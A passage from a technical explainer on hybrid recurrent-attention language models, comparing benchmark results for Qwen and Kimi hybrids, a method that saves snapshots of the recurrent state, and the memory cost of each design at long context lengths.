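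Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so some of the published speed figures are hard to interpret. Qwen3-Next processes prompts nearly 7 times as fast as Qwen3-32B at 4,000 tokens and more than 10 times as fast beyond 32,000. Most of that lead comes from using 3 billion parameters per token instead of 32 billion. The growth of the lead with prompt length is better evidence that the recurrent layers speed up processing.

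*Kimi Linear* offers a closer comparison because Zhang and colleagues trained the hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe. The hybrid has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. They report that it scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, compared with 47.2 for full attention and 47.9 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests in long texts, they report that the hybrid scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens and ran 3.98 times as fast as full attention. They state that it beat full attention on every task they evaluated, including the long ones.

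The Qwen team published a matched comparison in August 2026, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). It trained three models of 25 billion parameters on 480 billion tokens each. One used softmax attention in all 28 layers. The other two used it in every fourth layer and filled the rest with either Gated DeltaNet or attention restricted to a window of 128 tokens:

| Test | Full attention | Window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
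|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| MATH | 49.4 | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.8 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| EvalPlus (Python exercises) | 51.0 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 49.9 | 51.2 | 53.8 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests. This is good evidence that replacing three quarters of the attention does not harm performance in general, but the tests are short and provide little evidence about recall. Even the hybrid with 128-token windows beat full attention on average, which suggests that the tests rarely require information from far back in the text.

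For long texts, the Qwen team tested the finished Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a hybrid with 125 billion parameters. RULER reappears here, along with MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them. These scores are for the version with ordinary softmax attention in its 12 attention layers:

| Length of text | RULER | MRCR |
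|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 tokens | 99.8 | 97.1 |
| Up to 256,000 | 99.8 | 94.2 |
| Up to 512,000 | 97.7 | 30.7 |
| Up to 1 million | 90.1 | 20.7 |

The RULER scores are averages over a range of lengths, and the MRCR scores are for the longest text in each row. The hybrid's recall is close to perfect up to 256,000 tokens, whereas the released RWKV-7 2.9B starts to lose a single phrase at 35,000, although the models also differ in size and training. MRCR scores fall sharply between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The final stage of training used sequences of 256,000 tokens, so the hybrid, like both transformers and recurrent models, seems to do worse beyond its training length. The Qwen team gives no scores for a model with attention in every layer, so the table does not show how much recall the hybrid loses by not using attention in the other 36 layers.

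The finished model replaces softmax attention in those 12 layers with a sparse version. A small index scores the text in blocks of four tokens, and each query then attends only to the 512 highest-scoring blocks and the last few tokens. On a text of a million tokens, this makes the attention operation 7.6 times as fast when reading the prompt and 4.9 times as fast when generating. Recall did not fall, and the MRCR score at 512,000 tokens rose to 40.5. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) explains that the sparse version saves no memory because the layers still keep every key and value, plus the index. The memory saving comes from the 36 recurrent layers, which have no cache that grows with the text.

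The largest hybrid so far is Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks it below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the other models in its comparison. A model with mostly recurrent layers can therefore come close to the frontier. K3 keeps attention in a quarter of its layers, so its ranking is little evidence about models with only recurrent layers.

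Developers of hybrid models still disagree about which linear layer to use. The Qwen team uses Gated DeltaNet. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to Kimi Delta Attention improved information extraction by 2 to 4 points and mathematics by 2 to 6, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Earlier tests of Kimi Delta Attention without any softmax layers found that it struggled to retain information for long. In a hybrid, the softmax layers can handle exact long-range lookup, which may be why this weakness matters less.

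The builders also disagree about position signals. The Kimi models leave them out of the attention layers because the decay in the recurrent layers already conveys order. The Qwen team tried this too and saw little difference during pretraining, but after further training, the version without position signals was much more likely to generate text without stopping.

### Keeping old copies of the state

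A recurrent model can also keep more of its past without storing individual tokens. One approach enlarges the state and has each token read and write only part of it to limit computation. The state's size remains fixed, so the counting argument still applies, but with a higher limit. The other approach saves earlier versions of the state.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, take the second route. Their model runs an ordinary Gated DeltaNet and saves a snapshot of each layer's state every 512 tokens. Each snapshot A_m gets a short key of 64 numbers. Every later token computes a query, compares it with the keys of all the snapshots, and turns the scores into weights π with a softmax. It then reads the weighted snapshots and the current state with its usual query:

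    y_t = S_t q_t + π_1 A_1 q_t + ... + π_M A_M q_t

The softmax also includes a learned "none" option that contributes nothing, so the model can ignore its old states when the current one is enough.

Suppose an entry was at full strength when the model took a snapshot and has since faded to a tenth. With a weight of 0.9 on that snapshot, the read returns 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 times the original value. The snapshot also keeps information that the model has since erased on purpose. If a door was open then and is shut now, the snapshot still holds "open", so the read has to put little weight on it.

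Each snapshot's key must reflect its contents. After each snapshot, the model inserts a special token that reads the saved state. The result passes to the next layer, which uses it to compute its own key for the snapshot. In the first layer, all the special tokens are identical and so are their keys, so only the higher layers can tell snapshots apart.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained models of about 700 to 800 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, in texts of 16,000 tokens. The scores below are for finding information in a supplied document:

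| Model | SQuAD | SWDE | FDA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 34.8 | 45.0 | 31.4 | 19.2 |
| With snapshots | 37.7 | 51.9 | 44.6 | 23.3 |
| Transformer, same depth | 41.3 | 59.3 | 80.4 | 31.3 |

Snapshots close about a third of the gap to the transformer. The gap remains widest on FDA, where the task is to extract exact facts from regulatory documents. A snapshot is still a compressed state, and a fact degraded by interference before the snapshot was taken is degraded in the snapshot too.

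On texts of 32,000 tokens, twice the training length, the snapshot model did best on all six retrieval tests and got a perfect score on one. The transformers scored zero on all six, probably because their position signal failed at distances not seen in training. Within the training length, the transformer was perfect on two of the tests, and the snapshot model's average over all six fell from 60 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 39 per cent at 16,000.

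The FDA score depends heavily on the number of snapshots. Saving one every 256 tokens at inference, without retraining, raised the score from 44.6 to 47.5. Saving one every 2,048 tokens lowered it to 23.2, below the plain Gated DeltaNet. A scheme that keeps only six snapshots for a 16,000-token text, and adds new ones very slowly as the text grows, scored 22.4. The model was trained with 32 snapshots, so one trained with six might do better. So far, most of the gain depends on a memory that grows in proportion to the text.

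Reading only the four best-matching snapshots kept nearly all the gain on document questions (23.2 against 23.3), but the average on the retrieval tests fell from 51 to 45 per cent. It also made training on texts of 128,000 tokens more than twice as fast.

### What each remedy costs

The table estimates memory for a model with the shape of RWKV-7 2.9B after reading 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number:

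| Design | Memory after 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7, state only | 0.011 GB |
| RWKV-7 with the raw text kept for searching | 0.011 GB |
| One attention layer added | 1.0 GB |
| Snapshots every 512 tokens | 2.1 GB |
| Attention in a quarter of the layers | 8.2 GB |
| Attention in every layer | 33 GB |

A 3:1 hybrid therefore saves about 75 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues give as the upper limit for *Kimi Linear*, but its memory still grows with every token. If eight heads share each set of keys and values, the hybrid's cache shrinks to about 1 GB. The snapshots stay the same size, so they would then take more room than the cache.

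Snapshots also take more memory relative to a full cache when heads are wider, because a state grows with the square of the head's width while a cache grows linearly. The table assumes 64-channel heads. With 256-channel heads, snapshots every 512 tokens would take a quarter as much memory as a full cache, the same as a 3:1 hybrid.

Chat services reuse what a model computed for an earlier prompt with the same beginning. A recurrent state can't be rewound, so the server has to save copies along the way, which takes extra memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the serving program vLLM saves K3's recurrent states every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. A purely recurrent model would need such copies too, but they would be small. For RWKV-7 2.9B, one every 32,000 tokens would add up to about 0.3 GB over a million tokens, compared with 330 GB for a full cache.

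Searching the raw text uses almost no memory but takes time, because the model has to generate a query, wait for the result and process it. The model may also fail to search when it needs to, since a fact that the state has lost entirely may leave no trace to trigger a query. Attention avoids this problem by automatically comparing every token's query with the whole cache. Changes to training, such as repeating sentences, require no extra memory or steps at inference, but they can only help the model use capacity that the state already has.
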